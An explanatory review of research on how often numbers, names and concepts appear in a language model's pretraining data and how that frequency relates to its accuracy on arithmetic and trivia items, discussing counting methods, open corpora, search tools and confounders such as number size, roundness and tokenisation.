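# Pretraining frequency as a predictor of model accuracy on individual items

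## How pretraining frequency is counted and compared with accuracy

Pretraining frequency is the number of times that a term, a name, a pair of names or a visual concept appears in the data an AI model is first trained on. It often predicts which test questions the model will get right, even where one would expect it to be irrelevant. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J-6B, an openly released language model with six billion parameters, multiply 24 and 23 by each number from 1 to 50. The model was more than 20 percentage points more accurate with 24, which is more common in its training text. But 23 was also common, since even the "rare" numbers in the study appeared in that text on the order of millions of times.

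Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that properly understood multiplication would do about equally well on both numbers. It is harder to tell whether GPT-J recalls products instead of working them out, because a correlation of this kind can have several causes. Researchers have found similar correlations in trivia questions, ciphers and the recognition of objects in photographs, and each result depends heavily on how they counted frequency and tested accuracy.

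Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of a language model's training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. This process repeats over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Image-text models go through a comparable stage with pictures and their captions. An exposure is one occurrence of a given fact during training.

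Researchers then test the finished model on items, which are single questions, sums, sentences or images that it gets either right or wrong. In few-shot testing, the prompt contains a few solved examples before the item, and the model's parameters do not change. Razeghi and colleagues tried 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples and averaged the results over five random choices of examples. A test with no examples is called zero-shot, even though the tested concept may well appear thousands of times in the training data. A test is closed-book if the model has no supporting text and must answer from its parameters. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used closed-book tests of trivia, with questions such as which city Dante was born in. They put four solved examples in each prompt and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched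 one on a list of accepted answers.

Frequencies in ordinary text are very uneven. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. A few words therefore make up much of any text, and most of the vocabulary rarely appears. Names and facts are distributed in much the same way, and researchers call the many rare ones the long tail. Most questions in TriviaQA, a standard collection of quiz questions, concern facts for which Kandpal and colleagues found between a hundred and a hundred thousand documents in the training data. Because counts vary this widely, comparing items by factors of ten makes more sense than comparing them by differences in the raw count.

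### What gets counted

The simplest method is to count how often a single term appears. Razeghi and colleagues split the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mainly English documents, on white space and counted every integer of fewer than seven digits. The count includes every use of "24", whether as the hours in a day, a page number or a price, but not "twenty-four" or "two dozen".

Researchers can also count how often two terms appear together. In the arithmetic study, they counted how often two numbers appeared within five words of each other, such as the two numbers to be multiplied, or one of them and the correct answer. This co-occurrence count is closer to the content of the item than a count of one number, but it measures only proximity. A league table with 23 beside 18 adds as much to the count as a multiplication table does, while a sentence with the two numbers eight words apart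 adds nothing.

Matching text is an unreliable way to count names, because one name can refer to several things and one thing can have several names. "Florence" may be the Italian city, one of several American towns or a person, and Dante is often just "Alighieri". Kandpal and colleagues therefore used entity linking, in which software assigns each mention of a name to an entry in a database of people, places and things. They counted a document as relevant if it contained both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. When the software links names correctly, this method groups different names for the same person and separates people or places that share a name. However, a relevant document may not state the fact. For example, a page on Dante's exile from Florence counts as relevant to a question about his birthplace. When the researchers read a sample of 300 relevant documents,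 about 60% contained information bearing on the question.

For image-text models, researchers count concepts, such as a tractor or a species of bird. A concept's frequency is the number of training pairs in which it appears in the caption, the picture or both. Searching the captions is easy but misses anything the caption's writer left out, like the dog in a photograph labelled "Sunday in the park". An automatic tagger can search the pictures instead, but it also misses objects, and it is likely to do worst on unusual ones, which matter most in a study of rare concepts.

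All methods of counting facts in text have trouble with paraphrase. The sentence "The author of the *Divine Comedy* came from the Tuscan capital" states where Dante was born, but a search for "Dante" and "Florence" misses it, and an entity linker may miss it too.

### Open corpora and the tools for searching them

Counting how often something appears in a model's training data requires access to that data. Razeghi and colleagues chose GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo models largely because the non-profit group EleutherAI had trained them on the Pile, a corpus anyone could download. Kandpal and colleagues added BLOOM, a family of models with up to 176 billion parameters, trained on the public corpus ROOTS. Models released with only their final parameters, usually called open-weight models, cannot be used for this purpose.

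The choice has since widened. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit laboratory. Ai2 published both the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it drew the pretraining text and the mix of about 6 trillion tokens it assembled from that pool for training. A frequency study needs the mix, because the mix can repeat documents. If a page appears once in the pool but four times in the mix, a model trained on one full pass over the mix is trained on that page four times. The models also went through two shorter training stages, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another on 50 or 100 billion tokens to improve their handling of long documents. A fact that is rare in the main mix could be common in these stages, so a full count has to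 include them. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists the data for all three stages as released and documented.

Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other model families with published training data. In September 2026, the research institute IFM released K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters, also with their training data, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* of November 2026 presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The release includes 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at intervals during training. With checkpoints and a record of the order of the data, a researcher can in principle compare a model's accuracy on an item at a given point in training with how often the item had appeared in its training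 data by then.

An open corpus can contain text written by closed models. *Open and Shut* (2026), a blog post on what openness should mean, points out that Olmo's later training stages use mathematics problems generated by Qwen and reasoning traces from GPT-4, and that neither model's training corpus is public. This does little harm to frequency counts, because the generated text is in Olmo's release and can be searched like the rest.

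These corpora used to be too large to search quickly. Entity linking took Kandpal and colleagues about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text. The problem is now largely solved for exact phrases. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that uses a suffix array to search corpora of a trillion tokens or more. To build the array, a program sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the sorted list, so the program can find the beginning and end of the block in a few dozen steps, and the length of the block is the count. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used this engine to count sequences of up to five words in the corpus each model was trained on, either the Pile or OpenWebText, a smaller collection of web pages.

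In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the storage such an index needs to 44% of the size of the text, compared with several times the size of the text for a suffix array. They indexed about 46 terabytes, including the Pile and the 17-terabyte training set DCLM-baseline, and could count a short string in under half a second. Their index works on raw characters, so a search for the bare string "23" would also find 1923 and 230, and anyone who repeats the arithmetic study with it would have to exclude such matches.

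Two newer tools go beyond exact matching. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents words as vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar use, and searches 1.4 trillion tokens for phrases close to the query, allowing for replaced, added or missing words. This recovers some of the paraphrases that an exact search misses, but it also produces false matches. In the paper's example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62, although the second phrase is the wrong fact for a question about who won the gold. The tool can also relax its threshold until it has found a set number of matching phrases. That is useful for browsing, but in a frequency study it would inflate the counts for rare items, because their matches would have passed a looser test. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) instead adds related keywords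 to the query, and it tests this approach in a qualitative study of a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens.

None of these tools works for the best-known commercial models. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, and Ai2 observes that researchers often have only a model's final weights to work with. Researchers therefore have to count in a substitute corpus. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents in OpenWebText and scaled the counts up to the presumed size of GPT-3's corpus. They put the results in an appendix, with a warning about the sources of error. Some evidence supports the method. When they ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. But all five corpora consist of publicly available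 text, and the agreement could be weaker for a commercial corpus, which may contain licensed books or large amounts of generated text.

Other researchers use popularity as a substitute for pretraining frequency, for example the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page. Page views measure how many people look something up, not how many documents mention it. Another substitute is output probability, a second language model's estimate of how likely the correct answer is as ordinary text. Random errors in any substitute tend to make the relation between frequency and accuracy look weaker than it is, so finding no relation with a poor substitute is weak evidence that frequency does not matter.

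### From counts to a slope

Each item is scored right or wrong, so a plot of single items against frequency would show only two rows of dots. Researchers therefore group items of similar frequency and plot each group's average accuracy, called binned accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues put questions with 1 to 10 relevant documents in one bin, those with 10 to 100 in the next, and so on, and left out bins with fewer than 500 questions. Razeghi and colleagues also summarized the pattern in one number, the performance gap between the most frequent 10% of terms and the least frequent 10%.

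On such a plot the points often lie near a straight line, at least over part of the range. The relation is then log-linear:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(frequency)

Here *a* is the accuracy the line gives for an item that appears once, since the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the slope *b* is the number of percentage points that each tenfold rise in frequency adds. If *a* and *b* were both 10, for example, expected accuracy would be 30% for an item that appears 100 times, 40% at 1,000 appearances, 50% at 10,000 and 60% at 100,000. An item would have to appear a thousand times as often to go from 30% to 60%, and doubling its frequency would add only about 3 points.

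Gaining *g* points requires 10 to the power *g*/*b* times the frequency, so the required increase depends heavily on the slope *b*. Gaining the same 30 points takes about 32 times as many appearances with a slope of 20, and a million times as many with a slope of 5. The invented slope of 10 is close to a measured one. Kandpal and colleagues report that the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000, which is a little over 10 points for each factor of ten.

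If a stand-in corpus contains every fact a hundred times less often than the real corpus does, all the logarithms fall by 2, and the line moves sideways without changing slope. Errors that affect some items more than others do change the slope. The line also can't continue indefinitely in either direction, since accuracy stops at 0% and 100%. Items with a count of zero can't be placed on the line because zero has no logarithm. Kandpal and colleagues discarded such questions because they thought a count of zero most likely meant an error in the entity linking.

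### Three questions for each case

The slope relating accuracy to pretraining frequency measures different things depending on whether the researchers counted occurrences of single numbers or relevant documents. A weak relation may mean only that the count had little to do with what the item requires.

Most studies measure frequency in an existing corpus and look for a correlation with accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues did this and explicitly made no causal claim. Researchers get stronger evidence if they add or remove text, train a model on the altered corpus and find that accuracy changes with it. But training runs are expensive, and these experiments mostly use small models.

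Accuracy could rise with frequency even if the number of exposures had no effect of its own, because other properties also vary with frequency. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply. Famous people appear in more documents than obscure ones, and those documents describe them in more ways, so a model gets variety along with repetition. A common object may be easier to recognise in a photograph because photographers tend to put it in the middle of the frame.

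## Arithmetic accuracy and how often the numbers appear

Arithmetic suits frequency studies because every problem has one right answer, and researchers can generate thousands of problems from a short list of numbers. Razeghi and colleagues built 11 tasks this way. They tested GPT-J-6B on all 11, and two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on only the plain arithmetic tasks.

Two tasks were ordinary multiplication and addition, with prompts such as "Q: What is 23 times 18? A:". The first number was below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 problems per task. Two more tasks replaced "times" or "plus" with "#", so GPT-J could infer the operation only from the solved examples in the prompt. The other seven tasks were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes or decades to years, with 79 to 100 items each. The model had to answer without writing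 out any steps.

### The performance gap

The researchers averaged GPT-J's accuracy over all the sums that began with each number, then ranked the numbers by how often they appear in the Pile. The performance gap is the average accuracy for the top tenth of numbers minus the average for the bottom tenth.

Suppose a model multiplies each of ten numbers by 50 others, with these invented results:

| Number | Occurrences in the corpus | Correct products out of 50 | Accuracy |
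|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 million | 45 | 90% |
| 12 | 60 million | 35 | 70% |
| 20 | 55 million | 40 | 80% |
| 15 | 50 million | 30 | 60% |
| 24 | 30 million | 25 | 50% |
| 18 | 28 million | 20 | 40% |
| 36 | 15 million | 15 | 30% |
| 48 | 12 million | 12 | 24% |
| 67 | 6 million | 4 | 8% |
| 83 | 5 million | 5 | 10% |

With ten numbers, each tenth is a single number, so the gap is 90 − 10 = 80 points. The middle eight numbers don't affect it. In the real multiplication task, each tenth contained about ten numbers and therefore about 500 problems.

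Razeghi and colleagues also ranked the sums by co-occurrence counts. GPT-J's results with 2 and 16 solved examples in the prompt were as follows, with all gaps in percentage points:

| Task | Examples | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
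| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication written with "#" | 2 | 3.1% | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Multiplication written with "#" | 16 | 11.0% | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition written with "#" | 2 | 7.8% | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Addition written with "#" | 16 | 26.2% | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

For the gap to be 89.9 points, GPT-J must have got at least 89.9% of the top tenth right and at most 10.1% of the bottom tenth, in a task where it was right about a third of the time overall. The model may have memorised products, since the gap is largest when the count includes the answer. But 10 and 50 also appear near each other in price lists and exam marks, and 10 × 5 is an easy multiplication.

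The published version, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), reports different figures from a broader design, in which both numbers run from 0 to 99, giving 10,000 problems per task. With two examples, GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication was 25.5%, and the three gaps were 69.2, 83.9 and 87.0 points. Its accuracy on addition was 80.6%, and the gap by first number was 29.2 points, compared with 16.8 in the earlier version. The large gap in multiplication therefore doesn't depend on the original choice of numbers, but the size of the gap in addition does.

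### Floors and ceilings

The gap in accuracy between the top and bottom tenths can be large only if the model gets a fair number of items right and a fair number wrong. Suppose its overall accuracy is *A* percent. Even if every correct answer fell in the top tenth, accuracy there could not exceed 10 × *A* percent, so neither could the gap. Similarly, if every error fell in the bottom tenth, the gap could not exceed 10 × (100 − *A*) percentage points.

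These limits matter most for the time conversions. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and a gap of zero, but at that accuracy the gap could not have exceeded 4 points. The result with four examples is more informative, because accuracy was 96.7%, which allowed a gap of up to 33 points, and the gap by number and unit was only 2.9. With two examples, accuracy was 76.5% and the gap was 38.8. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that GPT-J could generalise here because the task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, though they say they may have counted the wrong thing. GPT-J did much worse at converting years to months, which requires multiplying by 12. With 16 examples, its accuracy was 56.7% and the gap was 58.7 points.

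At the other extreme, GPT-J got only one in a hundred year-to-month conversions right (1.0%) when the prompt had no examples. When the researchers ranked the items by number, unit and answer, that item was in the top tenth, so the gap was 10.0 points, the largest possible with one correct answer. When they ranked the items by number and unit alone, the gap was zero. A tenth of a conversion task is only eight to ten items, so the gaps are unstable even at moderate accuracy. For weeks to days, the gap fell from 70.6 to 22.1 points between 8 and 16 examples, while accuracy stayed at about 28%.

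The limits also affect comparisons between tasks. The gap for addition is much smaller than the one for multiplication, but GPT-J made few errors in addition. Those errors were still more common with the rarer numbers, since a gap of 16.8 points means it got at least 16.8% of the bottom tenth wrong, against 11.8% of all sums.

In the earlier version of the study, gaps mostly grew as the prompt included more examples, which Razeghi and colleagues took as a further sign that patterns in the pretraining data influenced the answers. Some of this growth is expected when accuracy rises from near zero, as it did in the tasks with "#". For ordinary addition, the trend did not hold in the broader design, where the gap by number and answer fell from 44.5 points with 2 examples to 22.4 with 16.

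The same caution applies to the GPT-Neo models, which were less accurate than GPT-J and had their few successes mostly on frequent numbers. Razeghi and colleagues report a much weaker effect in these models than in GPT-J, but failing at most sums limits how large the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers can be.

### Would a model that had learned arithmetic show a gap?

Razeghi and colleagues take GPT-J's lower accuracy on less common numbers as a sign that it had not generalised properly from its training data. They add that equal accuracy on common and less common numbers may be necessary for reasoning, but would not prove that a model reasons.

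The argument holds only if a learned procedure works equally well on all numbers. That is true of a pocket calculator, but a pupil who has learned long multiplication still makes more mistakes with 87 × 46 than with 20 × 30. The gap rules out a flawless general procedure, but so does the accuracy of 35.9% on its own. The gap also shows that the errors are distributed very unevenly, and the main question is whether they follow frequency itself or something correlated with it.

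All the numbers in the study were among the 200 most frequent in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues chose them because they expected the models to have fairly reliable representations of common numbers. So GPT-J's errors with 23 are unlikely to come from it having rarely seen the number, which appeared millions of times in its training data. The full statement "23 times 18 is 414" may have appeared very rarely, but the count of single numbers doesn't measure that. The study therefore didn't test rare numbers, such as most five-digit ones.

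In the published version, the researchers also tested for direct memorisation by removing sums with frequent combinations of numbers, which GPT-J was most likely to have memorised. Frequency and accuracy were still strongly correlated among the remaining sums, so they concluded that memorised sums can't be the whole explanation. I find this test the most useful addition to the paper, but it only removes one explanation, because a sum without a frequent combination can still contain an easy number.

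### Size, roundness and tokens

According to the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), frequent numbers tend to be easier to multiply because pretraining text contains mostly round numbers, common dates and small integers. If we rank the ten invented numbers above by size instead of frequency, the accuracy gap between the smallest and the largest is again 80 points, because 10 happens to be both the smallest and the most frequent.

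The time conversions have this problem too. The numbers that most often appear near "minutes" are presumably ones like 10 and 30, which are easy to multiply by 60. When Razeghi and colleagues raised the upper limit on the second number from 50 to 99, GPT-J's accuracy fell in both multiplication and addition. Larger numbers are also rarer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of frequency.

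The pair 24 and 23 is a better test, because the two numbers are almost the same size. Long multiplication does not explain why GPT-J does better with 24. If anything, 24 is slightly harder, because multiplying 4 by a digit from 0 to 9 produces a carry in seven cases out of ten, and multiplying 3 does so in six. But 24 is even and has many factors, while 23 is prime. Multiples of 24 such as 48, 72, 96 and 120 are familiar numbers, and a model may favour familiar numbers as answers, a tendency that researchers have tested more directly with ciphers. In that case, the advantage of 24 would come from the frequency of its products rather than the frequency of 24 itself.

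One could separate these explanations by fitting accuracy jointly to the counts, the size of both numbers, the number of trailing zeros and the number of carries, or by comparing many pairs of neighbouring numbers that differ in frequency but not in parity or roundness. The closest thing to such a control comes from counting rather than multiplication. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested language models on counting the elements of lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists of each length. In every comparison, accuracy had a stronger rank correlation with the frequency of the correct number than with its size, which is evidence against size as the whole explanation. However, the paper estimated frequency from the first billion words of C4, a public web corpus, and a round number like 50 can be frequent for its size because it is round.

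The way a tokeniser splits a number can also affect the model's answer. GPT-J uses byte pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pieces of text, so frequent numbers are more likely to get their own token. Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3's tokeniser, which uses the same method, keeps 710 as one token but splits 711. Nearly all multiples of ten have their own token. Splitting is unlikely to affect two-digit numbers, but most products in the multiplication task have three or four digits. If GPT-J does better when the answer is a single token, then frequency affects accuracy partly through tokenisation, and a study that held tokenisation constant would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

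Singh and Strouse measured how much tokenisation can affect accuracy by having GPT-3.5 add numbers of seven to nine digits. Its tokeniser splits these numbers into groups of three starting from the left. When they inserted commas, the groups started from the right, so the digits of the two numbers and the answer lined up. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's rose from 84.4% to 98.9%. The gain probably didn't come from commas being a familiar format for large numbers, because "#" and "$" worked about as well, and numbers written as 8#302#080 are uncommon in text.

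When the sum had more digits than either number being added and the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time. Its wrong answers of the right length always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Singh and Strouse think this suggests a systematic but flawed procedure, because loose matching to similar sums in the training data would probably produce more varied mistakes. They tested only addition and did not measure how often the numbers appeared in the training data.

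*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) finds no clear advantage for frequent numbers in text embedding models, which turn a passage into a vector for search and comparison. However, the study used no corpus counts and inferred frequency from the length of each number's vector in the model's lookup table. *Nothing from Something* (2026) compares models pretrained on a corpus with mentions of numbers and arithmetic symbols removed against models pretrained on an unfiltered corpus of the same size. The models trained on unfiltered text were significantly better at predicting text made up of sums. Unlike the GPT-J correlations, this experiment tests the effect of changing the training data, but it removes all numbers together. It shows that exposure to numbers in general helps, but not that a model needs more exposure to 23 to multiply it as well as 24.

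None of this work separates the effect of individual numbers' frequency in multiplication from the effects of size, roundness and tokenisation all at once. Razeghi and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have eliminated every confounder, and recommended interventions during training. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) treats tokenisation and frequency as effects that any comparison of numerical answers has to control for.

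### Memorised products, procedures and rules of thumb

A model could have a large gap without storing products like entries in a multiplication table. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models compute sums internally. The four included GPT-J, but most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

The researchers used activation patching to find the relevant parts of the model. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one component with its output for an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of the correct answer, 158, fell sharply, they counted the component as important. They then replaced the outputs of all the other components with averages. This reduced model retained 96% of the full model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer.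 In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each type of sum.

Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more likely as an answer. Others responded when the first number was even. Many neurons each give the correct answer, 158, a small boost, and together they make it the most likely answer, although no single neuron identifies it. The researchers classified 91% of the important neurons into types of this kind. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on problems that did not.

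Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. If they are right, the argument from the performance gap leaves out a possibility, because a collection of rules can apply to sums the model has never encountered and still work better for some numbers than for others.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the sums Llama3-8B got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons on average than the sums it got right. This gives little support to the idea that 24 should do better than 23 because it fits more rules. When the model made an error, the neurons together had given the correct answer a weaker boost. Frequency could plausibly affect the size of this boost, if training on common numbers strengthens the connections that favour them, but this is a guess because the researchers did not compare their neurons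 with corpus counts.

Another possibility is that models represent some numbers less precisely. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered the value of a number from its input vector with near-perfect accuracy in a range of open models. The remaining differences in precision explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the vectors reduced those errors. A model with public training data would make it easy to check whether the less precise vectors belong to rarer numbers.

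Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked from the training documents instead. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given answer would change if a document had a little more or less weight in training. Analysing a whole corpus this way would take too much computation, so they sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. They ranked the documents by influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions included two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. The models wrote out their steps.

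For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Answers to mathematical questions did appear elsewhere in the sample, and in a random part of it the researchers found results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

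I don't think this alone shows that the models had not memorised the steps. "3 × 7 = 21" must appear in a vast number of documents, and if the model learned the fact from thousands of them, no single one would need to have much influence. Comparing questions of the same type gives stronger evidence. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. Many of the most influential documents for those questions contained the slope formula or code that computes it. Superficially similar questions that needed no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents.

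The result is compatible with GPT-J's performance gap. Ruis and colleagues chose question types that the models answered with at least 80% accuracy, and the models could divide the work into small steps, whereas GPT-J had to produce 414 in one step. The sample might also have missed rare but very important documents, though the researchers consider this unlikely for such simple sums. They explicitly do not claim that reasoning in language models is independent of pretraining statistics.

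Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared mathematics with other tasks. They paired short phrases from each test question with phrases of related meaning from its correct answer, and counted how often both phrases in a pair appeared in the same training document. From these counts they calculated the probability of the answer phrase given the question phrase. They then checked whether the language model's probabilities put the pairs in a similar order. They call a strong rank correlation "distributional memorization".

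Wang and colleagues mainly used the Pythia models, which have 13 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. The correlation was strongest for trivia, above 0.35 for pairs of three-word phrases. They found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. In the larger models, scores on all the tasks still tended to rise with the number of relevant phrase pairs. They attribute the rise in mathematics scores to better generalisation from relevant text rather than copying its statistics.

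However, the evidence on mathematics is weak. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the researchers scored how closely the written solutions resembled the reference solutions instead of whether the answers were right. They also define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so a low correlation counts as generalisation even if the cause is a poor choice of phrases to count or a model that can't do the task. In another experiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions to resemble the training data more or less closely. The version with less common phrases raised the accuracy of OLMo-7B-instruct on GSM8K from 6.3% to 7.9%, but for Pythia-12B the difference was only 0.1 points. On trivia, the more common phrases improved accuracy, in some models by many points.

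### Arithmetic in current models

Small recent models still make many mistakes when they have to answer immediately. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them 16,991 multiplication problems, from single digits up to three digits by four. The prompt contained only the problem, and the model could produce at most ten tokens. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right, and the larger Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, got 50.4%. Gemma 4 E2B got 28.8% and Llama-3.2-3B got 25.0%.

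Qwen3.5-2B was 66.6% accurate on products of one- and two-digit numbers. In the published version of the frequency study, GPT-J was 25.5% accurate on nearly the same set of problems, even though it had three times as many parameters and was given two solved examples. Accuracy has clearly improved, but it still depends heavily on which numbers are being multiplied. Gemma got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit products right and 2.6% of the three-digit by three-digit ones.

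Accuracy also fell as the number of carries rose, for every problem size with enough carry-free sums to compare. Singh and Strouse had found no such trend for addition in GPT-3.5. A study of frequency should control for carries, at least for multiplication, because multiplying by a round number such as 40 produces fewer carries than multiplying by 47.

The wrong answers were often close. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1% on average, and a wrong tens digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. This would fit a model that combines a rough estimate of the answer's size with information about whether its digits are odd or even, much as Nikankin and colleagues describe. But the effect was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Bolton and colleagues did not count how often the numbers appear in training data, and outsiders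 cannot do so for Qwen because its corpus is not public.

When a model writes out its steps, the frequency of the original pair of numbers should matter less, because the model needs only short sums. To multiply 23 by 18, for example, it can work out 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 8 = 184 and then add them. The two-step sums that Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model solved at least 80% of the time had steps of this kind. Even a trivial extra step can help. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 repeat a long addition with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when they supplied the commas.

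Written steps don't guarantee a correct answer in small models. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested four-digit multiplication with written-out steps and found low accuracy until the models were fine-tuned on such problems. Commercial models are better at arithmetic, according to Bolton and colleagues, and often pass larger calculations to a software tool. Answers produced that way are not evidence for or against a frequency effect, because the tool multiplies by 23 as reliably as by 24.

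## Trivia accuracy and the number of relevant documents

A model can work out 23 × 18 without having seen the product, but apart from lucky guesses, it can only get Dante's birthplace from its training data. Trivia is therefore easier to interpret than arithmetic, because it only requires recall. Kandpal and colleagues studied how much text a model needs to recall a fact, and whether the amount of text is what matters. They counted relevant documents, then deleted them and trained a new model.

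### From a question to a document count

Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker, DBpedia Spotlight, over the whole corpus and stored, for each entity, a list of the documents that mention it. They then ran the linker on each question joined with its accepted answers, because the linker was more accurate with the extra context. For example, they joined the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" with its three accepted answers, "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy".

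Next, they took the most common entity among the accepted answers, which here is Florence. From the question, they took the entity that shares the most documents with the answer entity. Here that is Dante, the only entity the question mentions. The number of relevant documents is the number that mention both entities. If Dante appeared in documents 3, 10, 24 and 72, and Florence in documents 3, 8, 10 and 91, the count would be two.

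These rules can miss useful documents. A model that answers "Italy" gets the item right, but a document that mentions Dante and Italy without Florence isn't counted. The rules can also count irrelevant documents. Another TriviaQA question is which New York building William Van Alen designed, and the answer is the Chrysler Building. Far more documents presumably mention the building with New York than with its architect. If the linker recognises both entities in the question, the rule selects New York, and any New York travel guide that lists the Chrysler Building counts as relevant, even if it doesn't mention Van Alen.

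The researchers dropped any question if the linker found no entity in the question or none in its answers. They also left out counts of zero, so the correlations don't measure how often a model guesses correctly when the pair never appears. BLOOM learned from several languages, but they searched only the English part of its corpus, so their counts leave out pages such as an Italian one about Dante's birth.

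To check the counts, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 TriviaQA questions and read one randomly chosen relevant document for each. Of these, 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained only part of it, such as a page that names Van Alen as the architect of the Chrysler Building but omits another detail in the question, that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. The remaining 40% contained nothing useful.

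On average, then, about three in ten relevant documents give the answer. A constant share would not affect the slope of accuracy against log frequency, but the share is probably higher for rare pairs. A page that mentions an obscure architect and his only famous building is likely to say that he designed it, while most pages that mention Paris and France don't say which city is the capital. If the share is higher for rare pairs, the number of documents that state a fact grows more slowly than the number of relevant documents. A tenfold rise in documents that state the fact would add more than the roughly 10 points of accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues measured for a tenfold rise in relevant documents.

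### Counting pairs and counting single names

The largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents increased from 10 to 10,000. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the smallest model must have answered fewer than a quarter of these questions correctly.

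The GPT-Neo family, whose models range from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Both families also showed it on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the number of relevant documents predicts accuracy only because famous people and places appear in more documents of every kind. They also counted all the documents that mention the question entity, and did the same for the answer entity. Both counts correlated with accuracy across all questions, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A famous person in the question did not help if the corpus hardly ever mentioned that person together with the answer. A famous answer did not help either, which is evidence against the idea that the models did well on common facts just by guessing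 common names.
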